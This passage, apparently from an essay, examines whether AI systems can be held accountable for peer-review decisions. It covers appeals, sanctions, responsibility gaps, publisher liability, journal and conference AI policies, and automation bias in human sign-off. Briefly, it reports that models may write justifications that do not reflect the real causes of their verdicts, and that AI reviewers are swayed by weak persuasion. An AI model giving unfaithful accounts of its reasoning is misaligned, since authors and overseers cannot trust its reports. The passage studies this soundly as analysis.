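The lung disease authors might ask why the system rejected their paper instead of requesting a clarification. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker thinks an answerable agent must be able to answer such a question. Besides listing points in favour of rejection, the agent must be able to see the points in favour of requesting a clarification as reasons.

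A current language model can write a good explanation for rejecting a paper, but it is much less certain that the explanation gives the actual reasons. Yuan and colleagues found that a small model's verdicts barely followed from its own critiques, and in Xie and colleagues' test, the number of generic reviews influenced most models' decisions. A model influenced in this way could still write a justification that mentioned only the evidence.

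People, too, often judge first and construct their justifications afterwards, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt found. Smith discusses this finding but does not think it excuses them. On her view, people can be answerable for reasons they never consciously considered, as long as they had those reasons and others can reasonably expect them to defend their reasons. It would therefore be unfair to disqualify an AI system merely because it composed its explanation after the decision.

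A journal can also test a model's explanation in a way that it cannot test an editor's. It could delete the critic's objection from the file and run the system again 20 times. If the system rejected the paper 18 times with the objection and 17 times without it, the objection was probably not the main reason. If deleting the objection cut the rejections from 18 to 3, it probably was the main reason.

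This test needs the same model, instructions and documents as the original decision. EUI Library's *Accountability in peer review and responsibility*, a guide from the European University Institute, recommends logging prompts and outputs along with the model's version and settings. Even good logs will not help if the developer has withdrawn the model by the time the authors appeal. Present systems can supply justifications, and journals can sometimes check whether these match the causes of a decision, but a justification alone is not enough to establish those causes.

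### Listening to an appeal

The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) contains an older argument against automated decisions, about loan applications. A human adviser can consider something the form does not cover, but a computer can process only the kinds of data its designers planned for. This was a good objection to software that scored forms, but it has little force against a language model, which can consider anything the authors put in writing.

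A journal can still set up a model so that nobody can challenge its output. One chair whom Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed had used the AI summaries of reviewers' discussions at AAAI. The chair thought one review was terrible but had no way to tell the system to disregard it.

In the Times Higher Education essay *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that authors can question and persuade human reviewers, and asks, "What does it mean to persuade a bot?" A reasonable answer is that a decision-maker is open to persuasion if good arguments change its decisions and bad ones do not. Current models easily meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second is more doubtful, since after an AI author replied with promises of further work, the AI reviewers in ReviewerToo accepted more of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

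Suppose 100 authors appeal and 30 are right. A system that is too easily persuaded grants 27 of the 30 good appeals but also 28 of the 70 bad ones. It corrects most of the original mistakes, but more than half of its 55 reversals are wrong. A stubborn editor who grants six good appeals and one bad one makes only one new mistake but leaves 24 authors with wrong decisions. A journal could measure both kinds of error by testing a system on appeals whose merits the journal already knew, and it ought to do so before letting the system handle real ones.

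Bhardwaj also doubts that authors would work as hard to persuade a machine as they do to persuade a person, and fears that peer review would then improve papers less. That is possible, but authors who want to be published have a strong incentive to persuade whichever one decides.

### Correcting the record

If the system grants the appeal and has the right permissions, it can already write to the authors, change the paper's status and record why. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn that when an AI system acts on its own, nobody can simply take back a wrong output once it has deleted a database or advised a patient. A journal can reverse a rejection more easily, but it cannot restore the authors' priority if a rival group has published the same result in the meantime.

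The duty to correct mistakes can last much longer than any AI model. A journal may discover ten years after accepting an article that it has to retract it, and by then it will probably have replaced the system that made the decision. Editors leave too, but their successors inherit the duty because it belongs to the post. An AI system can carry out a correction, but only the journal can guarantee that someone will be there to make later corrections.

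### Bearing a sanction

An editor who repeatedly makes careless decisions may lose the respect of colleagues and eventually the post. A journal can restrict, retrain or switch off an AI system to prevent further mistakes, which is one purpose of a sanction. But there is no good evidence that these measures matter to the system. Bhardwaj writes that language models have no stake in whether a finding is true and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong".

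A sanction can also convey a message. According to Talbert, Shoemaker thinks that when we angrily hold people accountable, we demand that they understand what they have done to somebody else. A model can reply that it understands how much six lost months matter to a young researcher. An appeals procedure cannot settle whether the model actually understands this, so for now the authors have at most an imitation of the understanding they wanted.

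Talbert doubts that blame always needs this kind of understanding. People blame the dead, who cannot acknowledge anything, and hardened criminals who never will. It may therefore make sense to be angry with an AI system, even if the anger can't achieve anything useful. Human editors also rarely face serious sanctions, so the difference between an editor and a model is smaller in practice than in principle.

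### How responsibility can go missing

If an AI system cannot fully answer for a rejection, the obvious solution is for a person to do so. Long before language models, in 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to this in computerised systems. All four apply to the lung disease paper:

- **Many hands.** One company developed the model, another built it into the submission system, a member of staff wrote the instructions and an editor switched it on. None of them made the whole decision.
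- **Bugs.** The journal may treat the mistake as the sort of thing that happens with software, and so as nobody's fault.
- **Blaming the computer.** Staff may tell the authors that "the system" rejected the paper, as if that completed the explanation.
- **Ownership without liability.** The software company may profit from the product while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what it does.

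These barriers make it difficult to find the responsible people. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, goes further, claiming that sometimes no one is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

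Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The designers could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since they built it. The owner did not choose the behaviour either. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

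Matthias considers having a human expert check each of the machine's decisions, but rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because its makers intended it for places without an expert. He also thinks that society cannot do without learning machines. Both arguments apply less clearly to journals, which already have experts and have always managed without AI decisions. But he adds that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons, and a conference with 20,000 submissions may be close to that point.

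### The argument in steps

Combining these points gives an argument against letting AI systems make editorial decisions alone:

1. A decision-maker is accountable only if it can give its reasons, reconsider them, correct its mistakes and bear a sanction.
2. No present AI system can bear a sanction, because nothing that a journal does to it matters to it.
3. Therefore, no present AI system is accountable.
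4. People are accountable for a machine's decision only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
5. Nobody can foresee and control the individual decisions of a system that has learned its own rules.
6. Therefore, when such a system decides alone, nobody is accountable.
7. A journal owes authors a decision for which somebody is accountable.
8. Therefore, a journal should not let such a system decide alone.

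Steps 3, 6 and 8 follow from the others, and critics can contest each of the remaining five. Smith's view suggests that moral responsibility does not require a sanction, though authors may reasonably want somebody to have something to lose.

The weakest part of the argument is the requirement of foresight and control in step 4. A publisher cannot foresee what its human editors will decide either, and a journal that respects editorial independence would not let the publisher control them. The publisher is still responsible for whom it appoints and what it does when they go wrong. In many countries the law also makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody at the company was careless. If someone can likewise be responsible for AI decisions without foreseeing or controlling them, the argument fails even if no machine can ever be accountable.

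Step 5 is weaker for journals than for Matthias's lift. A journal can use a fixed version of a model that does not learn from the papers it judges, test it on old submissions and estimate how often it goes wrong. As Matthias would point out, that estimate does not guarantee that the next decision will be right, but journals have no such guarantee about a human editor either.

Critics of step 7 can point to decisions that nobody has to justify individually. For example, some research funders use a lottery to choose between equally good proposals. They cannot tell the losing applicants why their proposals lost, but they can explain why they use a lottery. Rejecting a paper for an alleged fault is different, because the authors can demand evidence of the fault.

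### Three ways to deny the problem

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of entity. *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, a podcast interview with him, covers Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility and the worry that applying them to machines is only a metaphor. In the lung disease case, the system might explain its decision, an editor might correct it and the publisher might refund a fee. The authors would then have most of what they wanted, although no single person or machine had provided it.

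This shows that a journal can avoid a gap, but not that it will. A flexible practice helps the authors only if somebody at the journal takes part. Another reply is that AI mistakes leave too many responsible people rather than too few, but it has the same limit, because if five people are each partly responsible, any of them can send an author to one of the other four.

In 2021, Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, compared AI systems with companies and other organisations. A company can pursue goals, respond to criticism and pay a fine, and people hold it responsible without supposing that it has feelings. If a company can be sanctioned without feeling anything, step 2 sets too high a standard for machines. List concludes that AI systems could in principle qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. For high-stakes uses, he would require either systems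 designed to function as moral agents or an arrangement that transfers liability to somebody else.

The comparison with companies helps the case for AI less than it seems to. A fine works because a company has money to lose and managers who will suffer if it loses too much, while a journal's AI system has neither. Someone could give the system a fund to compensate authors, but the journal would have to supply the money and would be the one affected when it ran out. In effect, the journal would bear the sanction, as List's second option allows.

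*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. People often face choices in which every option sacrifices something important, and handing these choices to a machine can relieve them of the burden of responsibility. An editor with room for only one of two excellent papers might be grateful for this. The lung disease authors would not be, because they complain that the system misread the evidence, which is an ordinary mistake rather than a tragic choice.

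### Whether a publisher can answer instead

The most practical reply is that a publisher or learned society could answer for its AI system as a firm answers for its products. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues recommend something like this for AI that assists reviewers. They say that reviewers who use a journal's AI system should take full responsibility for their reports, and that journals and publishers should "explicitly assume responsibility" for the accuracy and reliability of the systems they build or license. The team does not propose that AI review papers independently, so it does not explain how a publisher would answer for a decision that no person made.

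The EUI Library's guide also puts responsibility on the people and institutions that allow the use of AI. However, it divides that responsibility among publishers, scientific committees, universities and research funders, which could recreate the problem of many hands. A single named publisher would be easier for an author to deal with.

A publisher has some advantages over a named editor. It will still exist after the editor retires, it has the resources to search its records for other papers that the system rejected for the same mistaken reason, and it can pay compensation. But most authors who appeal want someone to reconsider their paper. A firm can replace a faulty product without explaining the fault, but an author needs to know why a paper was rejected to fix it or contest the decision.

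Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, people may be unable to explain their own part in it, the public may be unable to get an explanation from an institution, or the people who run a system may not feel obliged to prevent harm. Compensation such as a refund makes up for some of the harm when there is nobody to blame, but it doesn't provide either kind of explanation. It gives staff a reason to prevent mistakes only if the refunds are large enough to notice.

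Publishers also have weaker incentives to correct wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances. A bad paper stays on the journal's website, where critics can find it and demand a retraction. A wrongly rejected paper usually appears elsewhere, and few people connect it with the mistake. Product liability works partly because injured customers can prove what the product did to them, but the lung disease authors would find it hard to prove how a six-month delay had harmed them.

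A publisher could make its promise more credible by naming a person who hears appeals, has the expertise to judge them and can overturn the system's decisions without permission from the company that supplied it. It could also publish how often appeals succeed. Suppose the system rejects 10,000 papers a year, authors appeal 5% of the rejections and each appeal takes four hours. The appeals would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large publisher could afford that, and it would cost far less than having editors decide on all 10,000 papers.

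This arrangement would give authors who appeal most of what a named editor gives them. The person hearing the appeal could explain whether the rejection was justified, change the decision, and be removed for doing the job badly. That person would not know firsthand why the system rejected the paper, but authors probably care more about whether the decision was right. Authors at conferences that now have no appeals process would be better off.

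However, the solution works by bringing back an editor when somebody objects. Authors who do not appeal would still have only the machine's judgement, and their papers are not necessarily the weakest. Chakravorti and colleagues' interviewees thought that early-career researchers were less able to contest an unfair review and more likely to believe it. A publisher could partly correct for this by having people examine a random sample of all rejections, appealed or not.

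The publisher would also have to disclose that a machine made the decision. Okun accepted automated editing only if the publisher disclosed it. An author who believes a named editor rejected the paper will appeal to someone who cannot explain the decision.

Even if a publisher accepted liability for an AI's decision, Bhardwaj would object that the AI was not a peer. In this view, a peer takes part in the same arguments as the author and has a stake in them, and only a peer can decide that a paper "belongs in our shared conversation". But the objection also applies to some human decisions, such as a rejection by an editor from a distant field who has spent ten minutes on the paper.

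### What researchers will accept

Researchers' opinions affect whether a journal could use an AI system to judge papers, because journals depend on authors to submit papers and on volunteers to review them. Those opinions are not evidence of whether the system can judge papers or answer for its judgements.

The journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* surveyed its authors in May and June 2025. Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* that the journal invited 28,787 recent authors and co-authors and received 2,944 responses, about 10%, from 69 countries. The questionnaire had 13 questions, most answered on a five-point scale, and respondents added almost 3,000 comments. PhD students and postdocs made up 42% of respondents, and mid-career and senior researchers 55%.

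Most respondents supported AI for routine editorial work, such as checking that a manuscript is complete. Its most popular use was language editing, followed by assisting reviewers without replacing them. Excluding AI entirely drew little support, and using it in every part of the process drew strong opposition. Junior researchers were somewhat more receptive than senior ones. Respondents also wanted journals that use AI in editorial work or peer review to tell authors. Alves and colleagues summarise the community's view as accepting AI "as a supporting tool but not as a decision-making agent".

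The team acknowledges that people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The results also cannot show how respondents would feel about a system that had proved more accurate than human editors and allowed appeals to a person. Someone could oppose using AI in every part of the process and still accept it for some decisions.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 5,229 academics by the journal *Nature*. The survey described a reviewer who based a report on an AI system's output without disclosing it. Among respondents, 52% considered this wrong under any circumstances and only 5% considered it appropriate. These answers reflect views about secrecy as well as about AI.

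Chakravorti and colleagues' interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes each, give a better idea of people's reasons. Thirteen of the 14 chairs distinguished acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI. They mostly accepted it for grammar, checking references or organising a review, but not for judging a paper's novelty or soundness or recommending a decision. Some doubted that AI could make these judgements well. They also thought that a reviewer who makes a judgement should be prepared to explain it and take responsibility for the consequences, an objection that would apply however good the AI was.

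The team also analysed 448 posts about AI in peer review from LinkedIn, Reddit and X. It found a similar distinction between support and judgement in 97 posts (21.7%), and calls for rules, disclosure and oversight in 123 (27.5%). Neither sample represents researchers in general. The team recruited the chairs through emails, social media and personal referrals, and collected the posts by searching for phrases such as "problems with AI peer review", which would tend to find complaints.

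The interviews also cast doubt on whether institutions will volunteer to answer for AI systems. Nine of the 14 chairs said that peer review lacked clear, enforceable rules on AI. Some thought journals and conferences kept their policies vague on purpose, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because they feared liability or controversy. One chair explained that if an institution takes a firm position that turns out to be wrong, "someone has to take responsibility for that". Under a vague policy, individual reviewers and chairs have to decide for themselves what is acceptable, and others will blame them if they get it wrong.

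## What a human sign-off achieves

Most journals and conferences with rules on AI let it assist but require a person to decide. This gives authors someone to complain to, but it does not ensure that the person judged anything. Suppose an AI system recommends rejecting the lung disease paper, and an editor approves the recommendation after two minutes. The editor's name is on the decision the authors receive, but the system would have made the same decision by itself.

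### Whom the rules bind

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. The principles in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* apply to editors and publishers as well as to authors and reviewers. Anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and what for, and people remain responsible for the accuracy of what it produces. Nobody should upload a manuscript to a system that may not keep it confidential without the authors' explicit agreement. *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* adds that journals should have a policy on AI in review and tell their editors and reviewers about it.

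These principles do not cover whether an editor may let AI decide. An editor could follow a secure, disclosed model's verdict on every paper without breaking any of the principles, although ICMJE would still hold the editor responsible for what the journal published.

COPE comes closer to a rule on the decision itself in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021), a discussion document for editors and publishers drafted by Marie Soulière of Frontiers. It recommends that an AI tool never accept or reject an article alone, and that such a decision "directly involve an editor". For example, if software finds a recognisable face in a figure but no consent form, it may send the authors a request for the form, but an editor must decide whether to reject the paper. COPE holds the publisher accountable for both AI and human decisions, and wants authors to be able to appeal against either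 by the same procedure.

The document is explicitly not formal policy, and it predates ChatGPT. Its standard is also easy to meet, since an editor who clicks "approve" is directly involved. *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, a June 2026 guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, welcomed new work at COPE and elsewhere but found that reviewers and editors often still lacked clear guidance.

John Benjamins' *AI Policy* requires an editor who considers an AI tool indispensable to understand its limitations, discuss it with the publisher before using it and remain responsible for human oversight. The publisher does not use AI to decide what to publish. The University of California Press's *AI Guidelines* forbid reviewers to compose reports with AI and ask them to declare any AI tool that helped them evaluate a manuscript's claims.

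ICML is stricter with area chairs than with reviewers. ICML (2026) does not permit area chairs to use generative AI "in any form", but it assigned each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A forbids language models altogether. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand the paper, explore related work and polish a finished review, but not to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or summarise the paper.

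That ban cannot keep AI out of the reviews an area chair reads. Some reviewers work under Policy B, and ICML does not tell chairs which ones. It also tells chairs to take a review at face value even if detection software flags it, unless there is very strong evidence that a model wrote it.

Under the NeurIPS confidentiality rule, no one, from reviewers to program chairs, may share anything about a submission with a language model that the conference has not approved (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers may use the approved model only on papers for which the conference specifically allows it.

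ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* is more permissive. Area chairs and reviewers may use AI in their writing, but they must disclose it and submit both the assessment they originally wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and program chairs may check this material, which authors do not see.

### Approval without judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead an editor to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it. If the AI system recommends rejecting the lung disease paper because it wrongly concludes that the training and test data share patients, a trusting editor may never open the appendix that refutes this. If the system recommends acceptance without mentioning a real overlap, the editor may never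 ask how the authors divided the data. The second mistake is harder to prevent because nothing in the recommendation prompts the editor to look.

When the decision turns out to be wrong, the editor may take the blame for something the system largely determined. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that installed it.

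An area chair with too many papers and an AI recommendation for each could easily be blamed for mistakes they had no time to catch. The organisers would have chosen the system and set the deadline, but the chair would have signed the decision. NeurIPS reserves the right to punish careless chairs, which is reasonable if they had time to be careful. If they didn't, punishing them makes the sign-off look like accountability while leaving the cause of the mistake in place.

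Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a judgement "unowned" if AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye gives the example of a reviewer who submits a model's objections without being able to evaluate them, and contrasts this with a reviewer who uses a model to polish an independently written report.

According to Ye, a reviewer can adopt a model's criticism if they assess it independently, agree with it and can defend it, even though the model thought of it first. This seems right, since editors constantly adopt objections that reviewers thought of. If an AI system notices the shared patients and the editor confirms the overlap in the paper, the editor can defend the rejection as well as if a human had noticed it.

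Rules that only detect or record AI use therefore miss part of the problem. In March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) announced that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on language models that they had agreed to follow. *AI's Latest Casualty* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the episode that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to its source. Ye agrees that traces are useful evidence but argues that they cannot show whether a reviewer understood and endorsed a judgement.

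Ye proposes ownership checkpoints instead. An institution would identify the judgements that a person must own. That person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In peer review, these judgements could include assessing novelty, identifying weaknesses and making the final recommendation. Nobody would have to record every prompt. Ye also wants no automatic penalty for disclosing acceptable uses of AI, because a penalty would give people a reason to hide them.

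This is a better target than AI use, but Ye proposes it in a position paper and has not tested it. A careless editor could tick a box marked "I understand and endorse this judgement" as easily as one marked "approve". A checkpoint would need a way to verify the statement.

### What people did with AI drafts

The experiment closest to an editor's sign-off predates most of these rules. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2024) built *MetaWriter*, a tool for writing meta-reviews, and watched 32 machine-learning researchers use it. Its models, much weaker than current ones, were trained on ICLR papers and reviews from 2018 to 2022.

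MetaWriter coloured passages in the reviews by topic, such as originality or clarity. It also picked out key sentences from each review and showed where they came from. It could display a draft meta-review generated from those sentences, the reviewers' ratings and the paper's abstract.

The team tried to keep users from leaving the decision to the draft. They removed sentences that revealed a verdict, hid the draft until the user asked for it, and designed the process so that users would decide first. Users had to copy any text they wanted from the draft by hand, and a warning appeared if their final version was too similar to it.

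Each participant wrote one meta-review with MetaWriter and one in a plain editor. The two papers were borderline submissions to ICLR 2020, each with two weak recommendations to accept and one to reject. Two experienced meta-reviewers then rated the meta-reviews from 0 to 2. Only six participants had written meta-reviews before, so the figures for those six are rough.

| Average result | Experienced, plain editor | Experienced, MetaWriter | Inexperienced, plain editor | Inexperienced, MetaWriter |
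|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 17.0 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| Writing time (minutes) | 9.3 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Coverage of the reviews | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Justification of the decision | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.02 | 1.46 |

MetaWriter improved justifications in both groups, but only the inexperienced participants clearly gained in speed and coverage. Across all 32 participants, writing took three minutes less with the tool, while everything else took slightly longer, 9.9 minutes instead of 9.2. Participants had not simply skipped the reading, although they spent some of the extra time reading the tool's output.

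No participant submitted the draft unchanged. All six experienced participants strongly agreed that it was useful, compared with half of the inexperienced ones. Overall, 87.5% found the draft useful but only 50% trusted it. One participant noticed that the draft attributed a complaint about dense writing to all the reviewers when only one had made it. Someone who read only the draft would have passed the complaint on to the authors as a consensus.

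Another participant wanted to accept the paper and rewrote the draft to make its criticisms sound more positive. This person was clearly not deferring to the machine, but rewording an objection does not answer it, so the finished text may not have given the real reasons for the decision.

Participants worried less about their own judgement than about other people's. Seven feared that a good draft would make meta-reviewers lazy, and eleven worried that the draft could be biased. Only 28% said that MetaWriter gave them more control than the plain editor. The team also interviewed six ICLR authors, who rated their concern about such tools at an average of 3.6 out of 5. One said they would be upset by a rejection based solely on MetaWriter's output.

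These fears may be justified even though nobody in the study behaved that way. The participants knew that researchers were watching, received $20 an hour and could win a bonus for quality. They also handled only two short papers, not a full conference load. Meta-reviews written with the tool were more alike and closer to the ones ICLR had originally sent, which could mean that participants were following good conventions or the draft.

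The experiment cannot show whether MetaWriter affected decisions. Participants rejected the papers 79.7% of the time, as ICLR had, but this figure combines both versions of the task. The draft also contained no recommendation, so the study did not test what happens when an AI system gives its verdict first.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how an AI recommendation changes editors' decisions. The 2026 trial at NeurIPS gives AI help only to reviewers. Such an experiment would give editors papers with known faults and randomly vary whether they saw no recommendation, a correct one or a wrong one.

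Suppose editors are tested on papers that each have a fatal flaw. Editors working alone miss the flaw 30% of the time. Editors using an AI system miss it 10% of the time when the system correctly points it out, and 55% of the time when the system overlooks it and recommends acceptance. Wrong advice nearly doubles their error rate, which is severe automation bias. But if the system catches the flaw in 90% of papers, the editors who use it miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 55%, or 14.5%, about half the rate of editors working alone.

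The system alone would have missed only 10%. In this example, more flawed papers get through with human sign-off than without it, because editors dismiss the system's correct warnings more often than they catch its mistakes. A journal could still justify the sign-off because someone needs to answer for the decision. It would then have to make sure that the editors could do so, since their checking had not made the decisions more accurate.

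Real editors may do better or worse than this, and a proper trial would also include sound papers, which a suspicious editor might wrongly reject. The results would probably depend on how the journal presented the advice. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These are design features that make people think about a decision before accepting a machine's advice.

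### Conditions for a real sign-off

To answer for a decision, an editor needs access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, enough time, the power to override the AI, and reasons that hold up without the AI's help. A journal can test whether an editor has each of these.

Access means having the paper and the full reviews, since a summary may omit the objection that matters. Software can log whether an editor opened these files, but not whether the editor used them. The AI chairs in Xie and colleagues' test usually opened every file and still often followed a majority whose arguments were generic. A better check is to take a sample of decisions and ask the editor which passage in the paper the main objection refers to.

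A journal can use the amount of text to estimate how long an editor needs to read it. In Sun and colleagues' data, the average ICLR review had 509 words. At 250 words a minute, three reviews take about six minutes to read, so an editor who approves a recommendation after two minutes cannot have read all three, let alone the paper. People Sun and colleagues interviewed said that a meta-review of a full paper takes at least an hour.

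Mao (2026) reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* being assigned 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and having to find extra time for them during work and at weekends. At an hour each, those papers would take two full working days. A conference that assigns its chairs more papers than they have time to assess should expect some of them to sign off on decisions without exercising judgement, however strict its rules are.

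Competence includes knowing the subject and how the AI system tends to fail. NeurIPS expects area chairs to know every paper they handle well enough to argue about its technical content. A journal could test editors' competence by giving them a few old papers with known flaws, each with a plausible but wrong recommendation. An editor who accepts most of the recommendations is not a useful check on the system, at least for that kind of paper. Using old papers would avoid putting current submissions at risk.

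The share of recommendations that an editor overrides can be a misleading measure of independence. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or reject, and 100 are wrong. One editor overrides 20 of them, 18 correctly, which leaves 84 wrong decisions. Another overrides 100 at random and is right about 10 of them, which leaves 180. The second editor looks five times as independent but leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions. Someone therefore has to check whether the overrides were correct and look for mistakes among the recommendations the editor approved.

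An override rate near zero deserves investigation. It may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The second seemed likely in RI-Bench, where the AI program chairs almost never corrected the AI area chairs. The journal should also look at how much work an override takes. If approving takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation, a tired editor will tend to approve. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that bias. The editor's power to override also has to work in practice, which Okun's discretion over reviewers at Frontiers did not.

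The most direct way to test whether an editor's reasons are the editor's own is to have the editor write them down before seeing the AI's. ICLR comes close to this by requiring a self-written assessment. ICML's example of good practice under Policy B follows the same order, although it is meant for reviewers. The reviewer reads the paper with a model's help, writes down the strengths, weaknesses and three main reasons for the verdict without the model, and then uses it again only to polish the text.

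ICLR considers it misrepresentation if a chair uses AI to fill in the self-written assessment, or if that assessment differs substantially from the final review. The test can't work without the first rule, but the second could punish a chair for learning something. If a model points out a failed proof that the chair missed, the chair ought to check the proof and change the decision. ICLR would do better to keep both versions and ask the chair to explain the change.

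A first opinion can be shallow, and an editor may adopt a better reason later, so the journal should also question editors after they decide. A senior editor could choose one decision in twenty and ask, without an AI system present, why the deciding objection was serious and what reply from the authors would have overcome it. The editor has made the judgement their own, wherever it came from, if they can answer without looking up the AI's explanation.

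### Comparing workflows

ICML's ban ensures that an area chair's reasons do not come from the chair's own chatbot. It does not reduce chairs' workload, though, and a chair who averages the scores without reading the paper can defend a decision no better than one who copies a model's answer. ICML tells chairs to base recommendations on the content of reviews instead of average scores, but that instruction is harder to enforce than the ban.

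ICLR's arrangement gives senior chairs something to inspect and lets chairs use AI openly. The arrangement saves little time if chairs follow it honestly, because they must still form and write their own assessment. ICLR suggests that they skip the model and submit what they wrote themselves.

AAAI's summaries could save more time, but they reduce senior committee members' access to the discussion. MetaWriter's extracted sentences are safer in this respect because each one links to the review it came from. Some participants still found that the sentences left out context and reasoning, so an editor needs to follow the links to find them.

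King and Worthington's proposed scheme, described earlier, is a larger change. The editor would decide from the public-prompt review, the authors' letter and the private-prompt review, and would call in human reviewers only for hard cases.

The authors' letter is the best part of this design. If the public review claimed that the lung disease data shared patients, the authors could point to the appendix before anyone made a decision, instead of appealing six months later. The editor would also see an argument from someone with a reason to find the AI's mistakes, which should help counter automation bias.

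But authors have no reason to mention a flaw that the public review missed. The private review might catch it, though two AI reviews are much more likely to miss the same flaw than two human ones. If both miss it, the dossier will contain two favourable reviews and a letter from the authors that raises no complaints. The paper will look like an easy case, so the editor will not call in a human reviewer.

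The scheme therefore depends heavily on the editor's competence. At present, an editor who doesn't know a subfield can rely on reviewers who do. With a dossier, that editor may be the only person outside the authors' team to read the paper, and may be unable to tell whether the AI reviews are right. The journal would also need human reviewers to check a random sample of the apparently easy papers.

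The order in which the editor reads the dossier also affects their judgment. An editor who starts with the AI reviews will probably look for the faults they list. If the editor instead reads the paper and the authors' letter first, and writes down a provisional decision before opening the private review, they can use that review to check the decision. The public review would still have some influence on the decision, because the letter responds to it.

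Reading in this order takes longer. King and Worthington's scheme would save the hours reviewers now spend on reports and the weeks journals spend waiting for them. It would not reduce the editor's hours and could add to them, because the editor would have to do some of the technical judging that reviewers do now. A journal that replaced most of its reviewers with AI and kept the same number of editors would probably get faster decisions that nobody could properly defend.
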